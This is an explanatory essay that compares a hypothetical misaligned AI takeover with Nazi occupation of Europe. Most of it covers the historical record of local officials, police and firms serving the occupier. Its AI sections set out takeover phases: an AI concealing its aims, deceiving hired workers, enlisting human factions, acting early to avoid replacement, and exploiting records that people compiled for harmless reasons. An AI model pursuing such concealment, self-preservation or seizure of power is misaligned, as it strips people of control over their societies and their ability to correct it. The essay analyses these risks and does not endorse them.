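# Whether a misaligned AI would need mass human administrators as the Nazi occupation did

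## What the comparison with Nazi occupation claims

Between 1938 and 1944 Nazi Germany took control of most of continental Europe. In much of the west, the defeated countries' ministries, town halls, police stations and factories kept working under a small number of German supervisors. Fewer than 40,000 German occupation officers, unfit or too old for the front, administered all of France, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarises work by a group of economists. France then had roughly 40 million inhabitants.

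An artificial intelligence that tried to take power against human wishes would start with even less manpower than the Germans had in Paris. It has no body, so at first people would have to do most of the physical work it wanted done. The history of the occupation suggests that even a brutal conqueror depends on the people it has conquered, and that they might therefore be able to obstruct it. But an AI may later have machines to do the physical work, which no occupier ever had, and the spread of automation suggests that it could eventually stop depending on people.

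A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover occurs when humans lose decisive control over society to AI systems against their will. The researcher Carl Shulman defines takeover similarly in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He excludes futures in which humanity freely decides to share its society with AIs, and reserves the word for the overthrow of governments "by force or by hook or by crook". A general who seizes power with the help of obedient AI has carried out a coup rather than an AI takeover, though some of the writing on whether rulers still need people concerns that case.

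### The occupation in outline

Most of the dates and regimes below come from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Wartime Expansion*.

| Territory | German control from | Type of regime |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Czech lands | 1938–39 | Annexation; a "protectorate" in Bohemia and Moravia |
| Western Poland | autumn 1939 | Annexation |
| Central and southern Poland | autumn 1939 | General Government, under a German governor |
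| Denmark | April 1940 | Danish government at first left in office |
| Norway | April–June 1940 | Reich Commissar, with Norwegian police and administration |
| Netherlands | May 1940 | Reich Commissar over the Dutch administration |
| Belgium | May 1940 | Military occupation |
| Northern and Atlantic France | June 1940 | Military occupation, with the French civil service |
| Southern France | November 1942 | German troops; until then only the Vichy government of Marshal Pétain |
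| Serbia, parts of Greece | April 1941 | Military occupation |
| Baltic states, Belorussia, most of Ukraine | second half of 1941 | Reich Commissars, with military rule nearer the front |
| Northern and central Italy, Hungary, Slovakia | 1943–44 | Occupation of former or wavering allies |

Occupation governments fall between two extremes, supervisory administration and direct rule. In supervisory administration (*Aufsichtsverwaltung*), a small staff of occupiers directs an intact local bureaucracy. Hi-story Lessons, an educational site, describes western Europe this way, with local officials keeping some authority and the Germans controlling how they used it. Under direct rule, the occupier's own officials govern, and they remove the local authorities or reduce them to the lowest posts. Poland came closest to direct rule.

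In practice, the occupations did not fit these categories neatly. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk, in *Die Besatzungssysteme der Achsenmächte*, reports that Nazi theorists distinguished governmental, colonial and supervisory administration. He proposes six types of his own, based on what Germany intended for each country and how it treated the people there. Denmark is an exception even within its type, because Germany made a show of respecting Danish sovereignty to impress neutral states.

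### Who helps, and whether they know it

Administrators are the civil servants, mayors, registrars and managers who run institutions. When the Dutch queen and her government fled to England, the secretaries-general, the highest officials at the ministries, took charge of the national government under a German commissioner. Joods Monument's *Civil administration* records that the system stayed intact and that the Germans replaced only a few senior officials with Nazi sympathisers.

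Enforcers are people who watch, arrest or fight, such as police, informers and soldiers. Examples are a Norwegian constable who made arrests under the Reich Commissar and a security guard who follows an AI's instructions to keep engineers out of a data centre.

Producers make, move, build and repair things, and the word also covers the firms that employ them. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe* describes one producer, Wladyslaw, a Polish accountant who had organised a farmers' cooperative in the town of Wyszogrod. In 1939 the Germans took it over and ordered him and the other employees to stay on. The following April German police arrested him and his eldest son, sent him home after several hours and deported the son to a concentration camp. Wladyslaw went back to the cooperative and joined the resistance. The Germans publicly hanged him in September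 1942. The labels therefore describe acts better than people, since the same man can keep the occupier's accounts and work against the occupier.

Acquiescence is weaker than any of this. It means neither resisting nor actively helping, as when a shopkeeper obeys the curfew and says nothing when he sees the police take a neighbour away, but it is still useful to a ruler. According to the economists' account in the Wilson Quarterly, the Germans let Pétain remain head of the French state because he secured the "passivity" of the population and the continued exploitation of the economy.

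A second division, independent of the first, is between unwitting and knowing cooperation. People cooperate unwittingly when they do work that serves a takeover without knowing that it does. They cooperate knowingly when they know whom their work serves, whether they do it willingly or under threat. A builder who pours concrete for a data centre, believing that the client is an ordinary company, cooperates unwittingly. If he learns that an AI has seized power and repairs its generators because it has threatened his family, he cooperates knowingly. Shulman describes versions of both to Patel, saying that an AI might hire people over the internet under false pretences or bargain openly with governments that hope to gain from the deal.

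The historical comparison is limited here because the Dutch secretaries-general knew they were working under German occupation, even when they did not know what an order was for. Occupation records are therefore good evidence about how people cooperate knowingly, but they reveal little about people who do not know they are working for a usurper.

### Four phases of a takeover

In the concealed phase, the AI works inside human institutions and people don't know its aims. Shulman expects a takeover to begin in secret if possible, because early on the AI's chips sit in large server farms that people can find and destroy. Secrecy also keeps the AI supplied, because companies and governments will go on building the chips, power stations and robots it will later use as long as they believe their systems are safe. The AI gets the most human help in this phase, nearly all of it unwitting.

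For the seizure phase, when control is still openly contested, Shulman's historical model is the Spanish conquest of Mexico rather than the German occupation of Europe. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it. They allied with a small, better-armed Spanish force, which later subjugated them too. Human factions could similarly do much of an AI's fighting. Shulman adds that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer it needs.

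In the dependent phase, the AI holds power but its machines still need human workers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. This phase most resembles occupied Europe, where the population worked under the occupier's orders.

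The self-sufficient phase begins when machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Cotra's test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would need robots that could repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself.

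Estimates of how long the dependent phase might last differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, agree that today's humanoid robots fall well short of human workers, but they agree on little else about the timing. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He argues that machines in the physical world have repeatedly taken longer to spread than early demonstrations suggested.

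The phases need not follow one another neatly. An AI that waited in secret while people built it an automated army and automated factories could skip most of the middle phases. In that case, as Shulman tells Patel, the takeover might consist of little more than the automated army ignoring a government's order. But an AI might also move early, because it feared discovery or was about to be replaced by a newer AI, and then face a hard contest followed by a long period of dependence on people. Phases can also overlap, as when an AI holds one country openly while still working secretly in another. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the AI has become self-sufficient, because a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain and it is unclear whether they are still needed.

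### The argument, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Germany needed the work of local people to govern and exploit occupied Europe as it did.
2. People whose work a ruler needs can refuse to do it, and by refusing can limit what the ruler does.
3. Automation shrinks the amount of work that a ruler needs from people, perhaps to nothing.
4. As the need shrinks, refusal loses its force, so an AI with enough machines would escape a check that Germany faced.

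Testing the first premise requires archival evidence on how many Germans staffed the occupation, who carried out their orders, and what the occupied firms delivered. For the second, the useful evidence comes from comparing places where local people cooperated with places where they did not, and from political theories about why rulers need cooperators at all. Experiments and incidents in which AI systems persuaded or directed people are also relevant, because the power to refuse matters little if people don't want to refuse or don't see that there is anything to refuse. The third premise depends on measurements of the physical work that AI still needs from people, and on trials of AI in offices and police work. The fourth follows only if machines take over the necessary work before people understand what is happening and act on it. Published takeover scenarios are the main attempts to work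 through that timing.

Other writers have argued for the last two steps in the case of human rulers. In an essay that Mike Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, adds that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing after a coup if AI workers can replace the strikers.

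Conclusions about a dictator don't automatically apply to a misaligned AI. Unlike a dictator, an AI may start without followers who know whom they serve. It also depends on producers more fundamentally, because it will eventually stop running if its chips wear out and aren't replaced, whereas a general whose country stops making chips still has an army, though a weaker one.

Mass refusal could fail even if an AI still needed some people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. She points out that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough, even if everyone else refused. Lee doubts that it will fall so far until robots are much better, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. Somebody has to be at the mine in Chile, for example, to do the 1% of the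 work that the machine there cannot. He thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he does not think people would put up with it, or at least he hopes they would not. Western Europe under occupation gives some reason to be less sure, since most officials there stayed at their posts for much of the war.

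### Any rule and cheap rule

"Needed", in the first premise, can mean that a ruler loses control without local help, or only that the ruler keeps control but has to use more of its own personnel, use more violence or accept lower output.

EHNE's *Occupation regimes and logic* describes how Hans Frank, the governor of the General Government in occupied Poland, reported directly to Hitler and used repression to force the population into servitude, while in France the occupier relied on the collaboration of the French state. Germany held both countries until Allied armies drove it out, so it could rule without a cooperative national government, though having one reduced the manpower it needed. The Nazi leadership knew this. Madajczyk writes that Hitler and his circle often cited British colonial practice because it used little manpower, whereas they considered the French and older German colonial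 systems overbuilt and expensive. The rapid growth of partisan movements then made the British model hard to apply in the east.

An occupier may need some kinds of help from a population and not others. Germany ruled Poland without a Polish government but still relied on Polish labour. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the German authorities regarded the Polish population as a supply of forced workers. When some of his generals took an interest in Japan's softer methods in Asia in 1943, Hitler answered that concessions would never win lasting loyalty. He preferred to give up the goodwill of the occupied populations, send them to work in Germany, and put the Germans they replaced into the army.

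The resources needed to control a population matter when a ruler has enemies. Every German who had to guard a French railway was unavailable for the front, and an AI in the seizure phase would face the same tradeoff with whatever machines it had. Rule that ties up many soldiers or machines can therefore fail in a war even if it would be sustainable in peacetime.

Cotra's test of self-sufficiency asks whether the machines could carry on with nobody left alive, which bears on whether an AI could rule without people at all. Part of Lee's case is only about whether ruling without them would be more expensive. He expects factories to keep pairing a specialised robot with a person who brings it parts, because that costs less than a humanoid robot that can do both jobs. If he is right, people could stay in work long after machines had become able to replace them, and a strike by those workers would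 reduce an AI's output without endangering its hold on power.

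## Administrative records of German reliance on local officials and police

Germany supervised western Europe instead of governing it directly, partly because it lacked the staff and money to do more. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller give this explanation in *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison of France, Belgium and the Netherlands for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). Germany wanted order in the three countries and economic support for its war, and the existing civil services could provide both.

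Much of the detailed evidence on how this worked comes from the persecution of the Jews. This is a demanding test of what an occupier can get from an intact bureaucracy, because routine work such as keeping the water running also serves the local population and so shows little about obedience. None of the three countries had laws against Jews when the war began. The top Dutch and Belgian civil servants at first objected that their constitutions and the Hague Convention of 1907 forbade discrimination by race or religion, but they then cooperated under German pressure.

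### From a German decree to a list of addresses

In the Netherlands, orders came from Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Reich Commissar, or from one of the four German commissioners-general who supervised the Dutch secretaries-general. The Dutch ministries passed these orders on to the municipalities, where a burgomaster had clerks who kept the population register and policemen who knew the area. In France, the German military administration dealt with the Vichy ministries, which instructed the prefects, the state's representatives in the departments. The prefects then instructed the mayors and the police.

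*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) uses surviving lists to reconstruct how the Dutch Jews were registered and who carried out each step. In January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register before 24 February. Municipal clerks copied the details from the forms into the population register and sent the forms to the national Inspectorate of Registries in The Hague. The inspectorate used the forms to make two copies of a separate card catalogue of Jews, with the help of twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had imposed on the Jews of Amsterdam. One copy went to the German agency that later selected people for the transit camp at Westerbork. Trains began to leave Westerbork for the death camps in mid-July 1942.

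The Germans contributed only a decree, a deadline and an office to receive the cards. As far as anyone knows, almost no one refused to register. The forms covered 160,820 people, of whom the Nazis classified 140,001 as Jews because they had three or four Jewish grandparents.

The catalogue took months to finish, largely because 80,000 of the Jews lived in Amsterdam. The German security police did not want to wait, so they bypassed the ministry and told the municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish inhabitants. Overijssel, Zeeland and Zuid-Holland received the instruction in January 1941. Of the provinces Croes dates, Limburg was the last to receive it, in October. In Gelderland the German currency police asked for the lists, and in the small town of Middelharnis the local German commandant did. The mayors also had to report every change in the status of a registered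 person. In the first half of 1942 the security police told the municipalities to draw up the lists again.

The Germans depended on town clerks in hundreds of municipalities who could produce an accurate list when a policeman asked for it, rather than on any single official in The Hague.

The clerks of early 1941 knew they were working for the occupier, but they could not have known about the deportation trains. German state secretaries and senior officials did not meet at Wannsee, near Berlin, to discuss organising the deportations until January 1942. A clerk who changed his mind that summer could not take the cards back. An AI in the concealed phase could benefit from the same delay, since records that people compile for harmless reasons remain useful after those people would refuse to compile them.

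The Germans replaced dozens of senior Dutch officials, which took little effort, and kept the thousands below them. After a protest strike in February 1941, the Germans themselves made more and more of the decisions about Jews. Most of the top civil servants resigned or lost their posts, for various reasons, and Seyss-Inquart replaced them with pro-German figures. Hanns Rauter, the SS general in charge of the police, reorganised the Dutch force so that it answered to him alone. In March 1942 he told Karel Frederiks, one of the last pre-war secretaries-general, that Jews no longer came under the Dutch civil service. Frederiks protested in private and stayed in office. By that spring the Netherlands had moved some way from supervisory administration towards direct rule, but lower-ranking Dutch officials were still sending unemployed Jews to labour camps.

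### The Paris round-up of July 1942

French authorities had registered Jews in 1940 and 1941, and they had their own anti-Jewish policies. The Vichy government passed its first Jewish statute in October 1940 and a second in June 1941. In August 1941 the Paris police arrested 4,232 Jews, most of them refugees and immigrants, and held them in camps under French control. By the time the Germans wanted mass deportations, the French police already had registration files and some experience of mass arrests.

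In late June 1942 Adolf Eichmann, who ran the anti-Jewish department of the German security apparatus, planned to deport 40,000 Jews from France, 40,000 from the Netherlands and 10,000 from Belgium. He had trains but not enough police in France. EHRI puts the total German police force there at about 7,400 men, who also had to fight the resistance. The French police numbered about 100,000, including 30,000 in the Paris region.

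Karl Oberg, the new SS and police chief in France, therefore offered the Vichy government the greater autonomy it wanted for its police in the occupied zone, on condition that they helped to deport the Jews. Marshal Pétain, his minister Pierre Laval and the head of the police, René Bousquet, agreed, provided that only foreign or stateless Jews were deported. The cabinet confirmed this on 3 July. The Germans accepted the restriction because the agreement let them begin.

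The order passed from Bousquet through ordinary French channels. Jean Leguay, his representative in the occupied zone, helped organise arrests by the French police. In mid-July, regular French policemen in the Paris region used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews, including children who were French citizens. The camp at Drancy, outside Paris, held people until the trains left. According to The New York Review of Books, Leguay in 1979 became the first of several senior French civil servants to be indicted for crimes against humanity.

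In August the French authorities handed over more than 10,000 foreign and stateless Jews from the unoccupied zone in the south. The Germans did not yet control this territory, but the French government hoped to gain something by delivering these people.

Of the roughly 80,000 Jews from France who did not survive, EHRI calculates that at least 61% had come into German hands through the regular French police or died in French-run internment camps. Regular police delivered 24% of the about 107,000 Jews deported from the Netherlands and 17% of the about 25,000 deported from Belgium, where most of the arrests involving local police took place in Antwerp. Griffioen and Zeller conclude that the Germans alone could not have deported nearly so many Jews from France. But the figures also limit the argument that the Germans depended on local enforcers. In the Netherlands, more than 80,000 people fell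 into German hands by other means, including written call-up orders, German police, new Dutch units under German command and private informers who worked for rewards. The Germans had much better substitutes for local police than for address lists.

The French authorities also set limits on their help. In September 1942, protests from bishops and pressure from the United States made Laval stop the large-scale arrests, and thirty trains that the Germans had set aside for October went unused.

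### How many Germans it took

The historian Tony Judt's *Postwar* is a well-known source for the claim that a small number of Germans controlled western Europe. A 2005 *New Yorker* review, which Granneman excerpts on his blog, gives Judt's figures for France as 1,500 Nazi administrators and 6,000 German policemen. The review adds that a skeleton team was also enough in the Netherlands.

The police figure is of the same order as the 7,400 in EHRI's comparison, and the two could well refer to different dates or units. The number of administrators is harder to reconcile with other estimates. The Wilson Quarterly's summary gives fewer than 40,000 occupation officers, or about one German for every thousand inhabitants, whereas Judt's 1,500 implies one for every 27,000. The two estimates most likely count different people. Judt's figure would fit the officials who supervised French ministries and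 prefectures, while the 40,000 unfit and over-age men seem to include everyone in uniform who worked at a desk or stood guard. The larger estimate also applies only until 1943, when the threat of an Allied landing forced Germany to commit more men.

The police are easier to compare.

| Country | Population, about 1940 | German police | Inhabitants per German policeman | Local police | Inhabitants per local policeman |
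|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40 million | 7,400 | 5,400 | 100,000 | 400 |
| Belgium | 8.3 million | 1,800 | 4,600 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 8.9 million | 4,700 | 1,900 | – | – |
| Denmark | 3.8 million | – | – | 8,000–10,000 | 380–475 |

The German figures and the French police figure come from EHRI, and the Danish police figure comes from evidence at the Nuremberg trial. The ratios use rounded populations, and a dash marks a missing count. The Netherlands had nearly three times as many German policemen per head as France, so "skeleton team" fits the Netherlands less well than France.

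Even these numbers mix categories. Most of the 1,800 Germans in Belgium were military police under the army, whereas the German police in France and the Netherlands answered to an SS commander. Police and administrators together were only a small part of the German presence. Security troops guarded railways and depots, and the garrison consisted of divisions that manned the coast or were recovering from the eastern front. A count of administrators can leave out all the soldiers whose presence made the administrators' orders credible.

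Norway is the extreme case. Germany kept several hundred thousand soldiers there, in a country of about three million people, mainly because Hitler feared a British landing. Counting them all would overstate how many soldiers Germany needed to rule Norway, because most would have been there even if the whole population had supported the Nazis. But their presence probably still influenced Norwegian officials, so they can't be left out entirely.

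In February 1941 the underground Communist Party organised a strike in Amsterdam and the surrounding towns against the violent arrest of more than 400 Jewish men. The strike surprised the German authorities, who used police troops to suppress it brutally within two days. Afterwards a few officials resumed supervision, but only because a larger armed force had been available when they could not keep control alone.

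Denmark is a longer test case. It had the lightest occupation regime in the west and, for a time, the one officials in Berlin admired most. Germany set up no formal occupation authority there and worked through its diplomats. From late 1942 its plenipotentiary was Werner Best, an SS lawyer who had served in the military administration in Paris and written a comparison of the German occupation administrations in 1941. In January 1943 an SS committee described Best's work in Denmark as a classic example of German policy, according to a document the French prosecution read out at Nuremberg (transcript published by Harvard Law School).

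Seven months later, after strikes and sabotage, Best came back from Berlin with an ultimatum requiring the Danish government to ban strikes and public gatherings, censor the press with German help and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused. The Germans declared a state of emergency, took hostages, and attacked and disarmed the Danish army and navy. The king, the cabinet and parliament stopped carrying out their duties, while senior civil servants ran the country by issuing what they called laws of necessity.

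Germany thus lost the cooperation of the Danish government but kept the Danish administration, and it needed soldiers to get through the change. A small staff was enough for routine rule only if a much larger force could step in when the routine broke down. The unoccupied zone of France shows that this force did not have to be in the same town, or even the same territory. Vichy officials there knew where the German army was, and in November 1942 it occupied the zone within days. An AI in the seizure phase could not count on the obedience that a few German supervisors enjoyed unless it had machines or human allies that could respond when the first officials stopped work.

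### What local staff supplied

The French police's most obvious contribution was manpower. To replace them man for man, Germany would have had to find another 100,000 policemen who were not at the front, and these men would not have spoken French. A German in a Lyon police station could not have followed a telephone call, read a neighbour's letter of denunciation or noticed that a man's accent did not match his papers.

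Local administrations also held the files, though their quality was very uneven. The Dutch historian Johan Blom, whose argument Croes summarises, gives particular weight to the almost complete registration of the Dutch population and to identity cards that were hard to forge. In Belgium and France, the population registers were less efficient because people had a longer habit of evading the authorities. Croes doubts that historians have properly tested such explanations, since they compare whole countries using a limited number of observations. Still, the German police repeatedly asked Dutch towns for lists, which suggests that the lists were useful to them.

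Files go out of date when people move or hide, and then the occupier needs local knowledge. From October 1942 the German police in Belgium were mostly reduced to tracking down Jews in hiding. They used Belgian informers and pro-German collaborators because local people could notice signs that a stranger would miss, such as a farm household buying more bread than before.

Legitimacy is harder to measure. A French constable who arrested a family in July 1942 had his orders from his own superiors, under a government that most of the French parliament had voted into power, so he did not have to decide whether to obey a German. Vichy's postal censors read about 300,000 letters a week. They estimated that 20% to 30% of the population still supported state collaboration after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, and that support for Pétain himself was higher. These estimates are uncertain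 because people who suspected that a censor would read their letters may not have written what they thought. But they suggest that people accepted Pétain's authority to give orders in a way they did not accept a German general's.

From September 1944 the Germans occupied Denmark without the help of its police. By that summer they had failed to gain influence over the police leaders or the ranks, and German commanders feared what 8,000 to 10,000 well-trained men might do if the Allies invaded. On 19 September the Germans set off a false air-raid alarm, stormed the police stations with help from regular troops and deported many of the policemen to concentration camps. The country had no police for the rest of the war. Crime rose so sharply that insurance premiums multiplied, and according to the Danish government's report to the tribunal, only the discipline of the population prevented chaos,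 though that government had reasons to praise its own citizens. The Germans still kept control of Denmark until the surrender. They had given up public order to remove a threat, which was acceptable to them because they cared little about the inhabitants' safety.

An AI with access to the relevant databases could read every file in every European language and draw up lists without clerks. However, it would have nobody to make arrests, and no local leader like Pétain to lend it legitimacy unless it could recruit one. These would be its greatest shortages, whereas the Germans were short of almost everything except an army.

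### Why officials stayed at their posts

Dutch officials initially stayed in their posts because their own government had told them to. According to *Initial Choices and Conditions*, a comparative history of Dutch and French responses to defeat, the Dutch cabinet adopted guidelines in 1937–38 for an enemy occupation. The monarch and ministers were to go into exile, conduct diplomacy and administer the overseas empire. The secretaries-general and the civil service were to remain and, "in the interests of the population", keep the administration working as well as possible.

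International law supported the plan. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 obliges an occupier to restore public order while respecting the laws in force unless "absolutely prevented". The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti describes this idea as stewardship, in which the legitimate government keeps sovereignty and the occupier exercises authority temporarily. On that view, a judge or policeman who kept working was not a traitor. The scheme assumed that one could separate the occupier's military interests from the population's daily life, which was impossible in a war that drew on whole economies.

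The Dutch guidelines told officials to stay only as long as their work did the population more good than harm, and to judge for themselves when it no longer did. In practice, each official faced this decision alone and could always put it off. When Rauter took control of Jewish affairs away from the civil service, Frederiks could tell himself that everyone else in the country still needed a competent interior ministry. The safeguard was weak because he may have been right about that.

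Officials in Belgium and the Netherlands also stayed because they feared the Germans would otherwise give their posts to local fascists from the National Socialist Movement in the Netherlands, or the Flemish National League and the Rexists in Belgium. Another reason was that both countries had been cut off from their overseas markets and depended on Germany to keep their economies running. The fear of fascists was reasonable, since pro-German appointees did replace most of the Dutch secretaries-general who left. But staying did not prevent such appointments, and it gave the Germans a working administration in the meantime. The Danish fascists would have been poor replacements, as they won only about 2.5% of the vote and three of 149 seats in the March 1943 election.

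France had no such plan, because its leaders had not expected to lose. As the army collapsed in June 1940, the prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted to follow the Dutch example and continue the war from overseas. General Maxime Weygand, the commander-in-chief, thought a surrender by the army alone would insult its honour, and demanded an armistice. Pétain told the cabinet that leaving the country would be desertion. Reynaud resigned on 16 June and Pétain replaced him, so French officials now served a government on French soil that had chosen to work with the Germans.

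The political scientists Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, use this choice to question the common assumption that nationalism makes people resist a foreign army. France was highly nationalistic, yet most of its citizens passively accommodated the occupation. Both resisters and collaborators were nationalists, so nationalism cannot explain why one man joined the resistance and another joined the Vichy police. They argue that domestic politics and expectations about the war mattered instead. The French right thought Germany would win and saw collaboration as a way to suppress the French left. Vichy passed up opportunities to fight on in 1940 and to change sides later.

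If Kocher and colleagues are right, the occupier could get French cooperation without winning people over to its own cause, as long as a French faction wanted something that German power could help it get. Oberg's bargain over the police worked the same way on a smaller scale. An AI that bargained openly with governments, as Shulman imagines, could exploit the same motive, provided its partners expected it to win.

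No government has issued instructions like the Dutch ones telling civil servants to stay at work under an AI that has seized power, and no treaty describes such an AI as a lawful steward. In the open phases of a takeover, officials could therefore be quicker to leave than they were in 1940. In the concealed phase this would make no difference, because officials would believe they were obeying their own government.

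### Committed collaborators and people who kept working

France has an unusually good count of the minority who were committed collaborators. In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) digitised a 2,106-page list that French military intelligence compiled in 1944 and 1945 under Colonel Paul Paillole. Paillole had run agents inside France during the war, and some of his material came directly from collaborators' offices. In a 1943 raid, his side abducted six men and captured a file naming every member of a fascist party.

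The list contains 95,314 entries, or about one for every 420 inhabitants. The largest groups are members of two fascist parties (17,968 and 9,403) and the 15,404 men of the Milice, a paramilitary force that hunted resisters and Jews. Another 5,274 people worked for the Gestapo and 3,092 for German intelligence. Only 1,550 appear as economic collaborators, so the list clearly leaves out most of the people whose factories filled German orders. Paillole's staff described the people listed as suspects who deserved investigation, so some may have done nothing. The list also surely omits people who collaborated extensively.

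Cagé and colleagues use the list to test how far a trusted leader could draw people towards collaboration. The French army rotated its regiments through the battle of Verdun in 1916, and about half of France's municipalities had a home regiment that happened to serve there while Pétain was in direct command. Before the First World War these places had voted much like their neighbours. In the 1940s they produced about 7% more collaborators per head than similar municipalities in the same department. Regiments that reached Verdun after Pétain's promotion on 1 May 1916 had no such effect on their home towns, and neither did service under Pétain elsewhere. Cagé and colleagues conclude that Pétain and the veterans who shared his fame made collaboration respectable. No German official could have done this. But the effect is modest, and because it concerns people who joined parties and militias,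 it does not show how many clerks stayed in their jobs because of Pétain.

Those clerks, along with the policemen, railwaymen and teachers, far outnumbered the people on Paillole's list. The regular police alone were about as numerous as all the listed suspects. In an earlier essay, *The Past is Another Country*, Judt divides most of occupied Europe into a minority who collaborated and a majority who accepted the Germans with resignation, and he argues that the Nazis could never have kept their hold for so long otherwise. Poland suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, but it is more convincing as an explanation of why western Europe was so easy to hold.

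How willingly the majority worked is less certain. Grabowski writes in *Post-war Police Investigations in France* that the role of local police in the Holocaust is poorly researched and that the files of post-war investigations are especially important for studying it. But the men questioned in those investigations had good reason to present themselves as reluctant.

In early September 1942, the Germans had regular Dutch policemen in Amsterdam arrest Jews from house to house during the evening curfew. Within weeks the policemen had become so reluctant that special units of Dutch National Socialists took over. A few committed men could thus do the work of a much larger, less willing force, but the Jews they were looking for had registered their names and addresses with ordinary municipal clerks more than a year before.

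## Business records of how occupied firms and workers supplied Germany

Germany bought most of what it took from western Europe. After a first wave of looting in 1940, the German army and its contractors placed orders with local firms, whose own managers hired the workers, planned the shifts and sent the bill. Pierre Arnoult, a French inspector of finances, later wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, "but they paid with the money that they stole from us". Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), whose work the Wilson Quarterly summarises, use his remark as a motto in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* and trace where the money came from.

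### How Germany paid its suppliers

The invading army brought its own banknotes, which soldiers spent in French shops. Nobody could use the notes in Germany, so any inflation they caused stayed in France. The Banque de France had to exchange them for francs and charge the cost to the French government. At the armistice talks the Germans then demanded 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it actually cost. In the French negotiators' account, the head of the German economic delegation, Hans Hemmen, said that Germany would spend the money inside France, and the sum was large enough to "buy the whole of France".

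The money went into an account at the Banque de France that the German authorities could draw on. If the army wanted trucks, a procurement officer signed a contract with a French manufacturer, the bank paid the firm in francs, and the French state owed the bank. Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* describes the same arrangement at the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway. In Poland the Germans founded a new central bank to make it possible.

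Germany paid for most imports through a clearing account. A German importer paid marks into the account, the French authorities paid the exporter in francs, and the two states were supposed to settle the difference later. Germany bought far more than it sold, and by the end of 1943 it owed France 118.8 billion francs. It had also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least 50%. A German buyer therefore paid 1,000 marks for a machine priced at 20,000 francs, instead of about 1,500 at a fair rate.

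To the firm, this looked much like ordinary trade, since it received money it could spend, often a lot of it. Dutch industry boomed in the first years of the occupation after a long slump, and Danish companies made good profits, which Denmark kept quiet about after the war.

Firms also had reasons to fear refusing German orders, even without a German manager in the plant. The authorities rationed coal, metals and other materials, and in Belgium the German military command argued with the offices that distributed them over how much to leave for the civilian market. A factory without German orders could run short of materials and close, exposing its workers to the labour draft. In September 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed with his French counterpart Jean Bichelonne to exempt workers at designated French factories from the draft, so employers could protect their staff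 by accepting German orders.

The Vichy government did much of the remaining work. According to The Wilson Quarterly, it handed over far more money and manpower than the armistice required, because in 1941 its leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted France to have a better place in postwar Europe. It controlled wages and prices and tried to recover newly created francs before they could drive up prices, a policy it called "closing the circuit". It raised taxes, sold bonds to the public and pressed banks to buy more. Taxes covered 30% of the transfers to Germany, borrowing 36% and newly created money 34%.

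The circuit brought in people who never dealt with a German. A shopkeeper who put his savings into a government bond because rationing left little else to buy helped pay for German trucks. He probably knew this in a general way, but nobody asked him to decide whether to help. Investors did judge Vichy's prospects, though, and White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* reports that they demanded higher interest on its bonds than on those of the republic it had replaced. The gap was still well under two percentage points in early 1943, and it widened as Germany's chances of winning declined.

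### What France paid

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the payments add up to 111% of what France produced in 1939. White puts the total at 147% with looted goods included. By comparison, the reparations France paid after its defeat in 1871 came to 25% of a year's GDP.

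An occupier that controls a central bank can get as many francs as it wants, but it can buy only what people are making. At first the Germans could not spend all the money. They cut the daily charge to 300 million francs in May 1941 and raised it to 500 million when the war in the east went badly.

To estimate what the payments cost the French, Occhino and colleagues begin with the cheapest way France could have paid, which was to borrow the whole sum abroad and spread the cost over many years. The yearly burden, as a share of GDP, would then have been

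burden = (r − n) / (1 + n) × debt / GDP

where r is the interest rate and n the growth rate. With interest at 4.4%, growth at 2% and a debt of 111% of GDP, this comes to 2.6%. But Vichy could not borrow abroad. For the actual cost they used a neoclassical growth model, in which households decide how much to work, consume and save over many years and markets work perfectly except where policy interferes. They then added the payments, higher taxes, wage and price controls, and the loss of workers to Germany. In the 2006 version, the payments required the French to consume 16% less for twenty years, and the controls and the labour draft added substantially to that.

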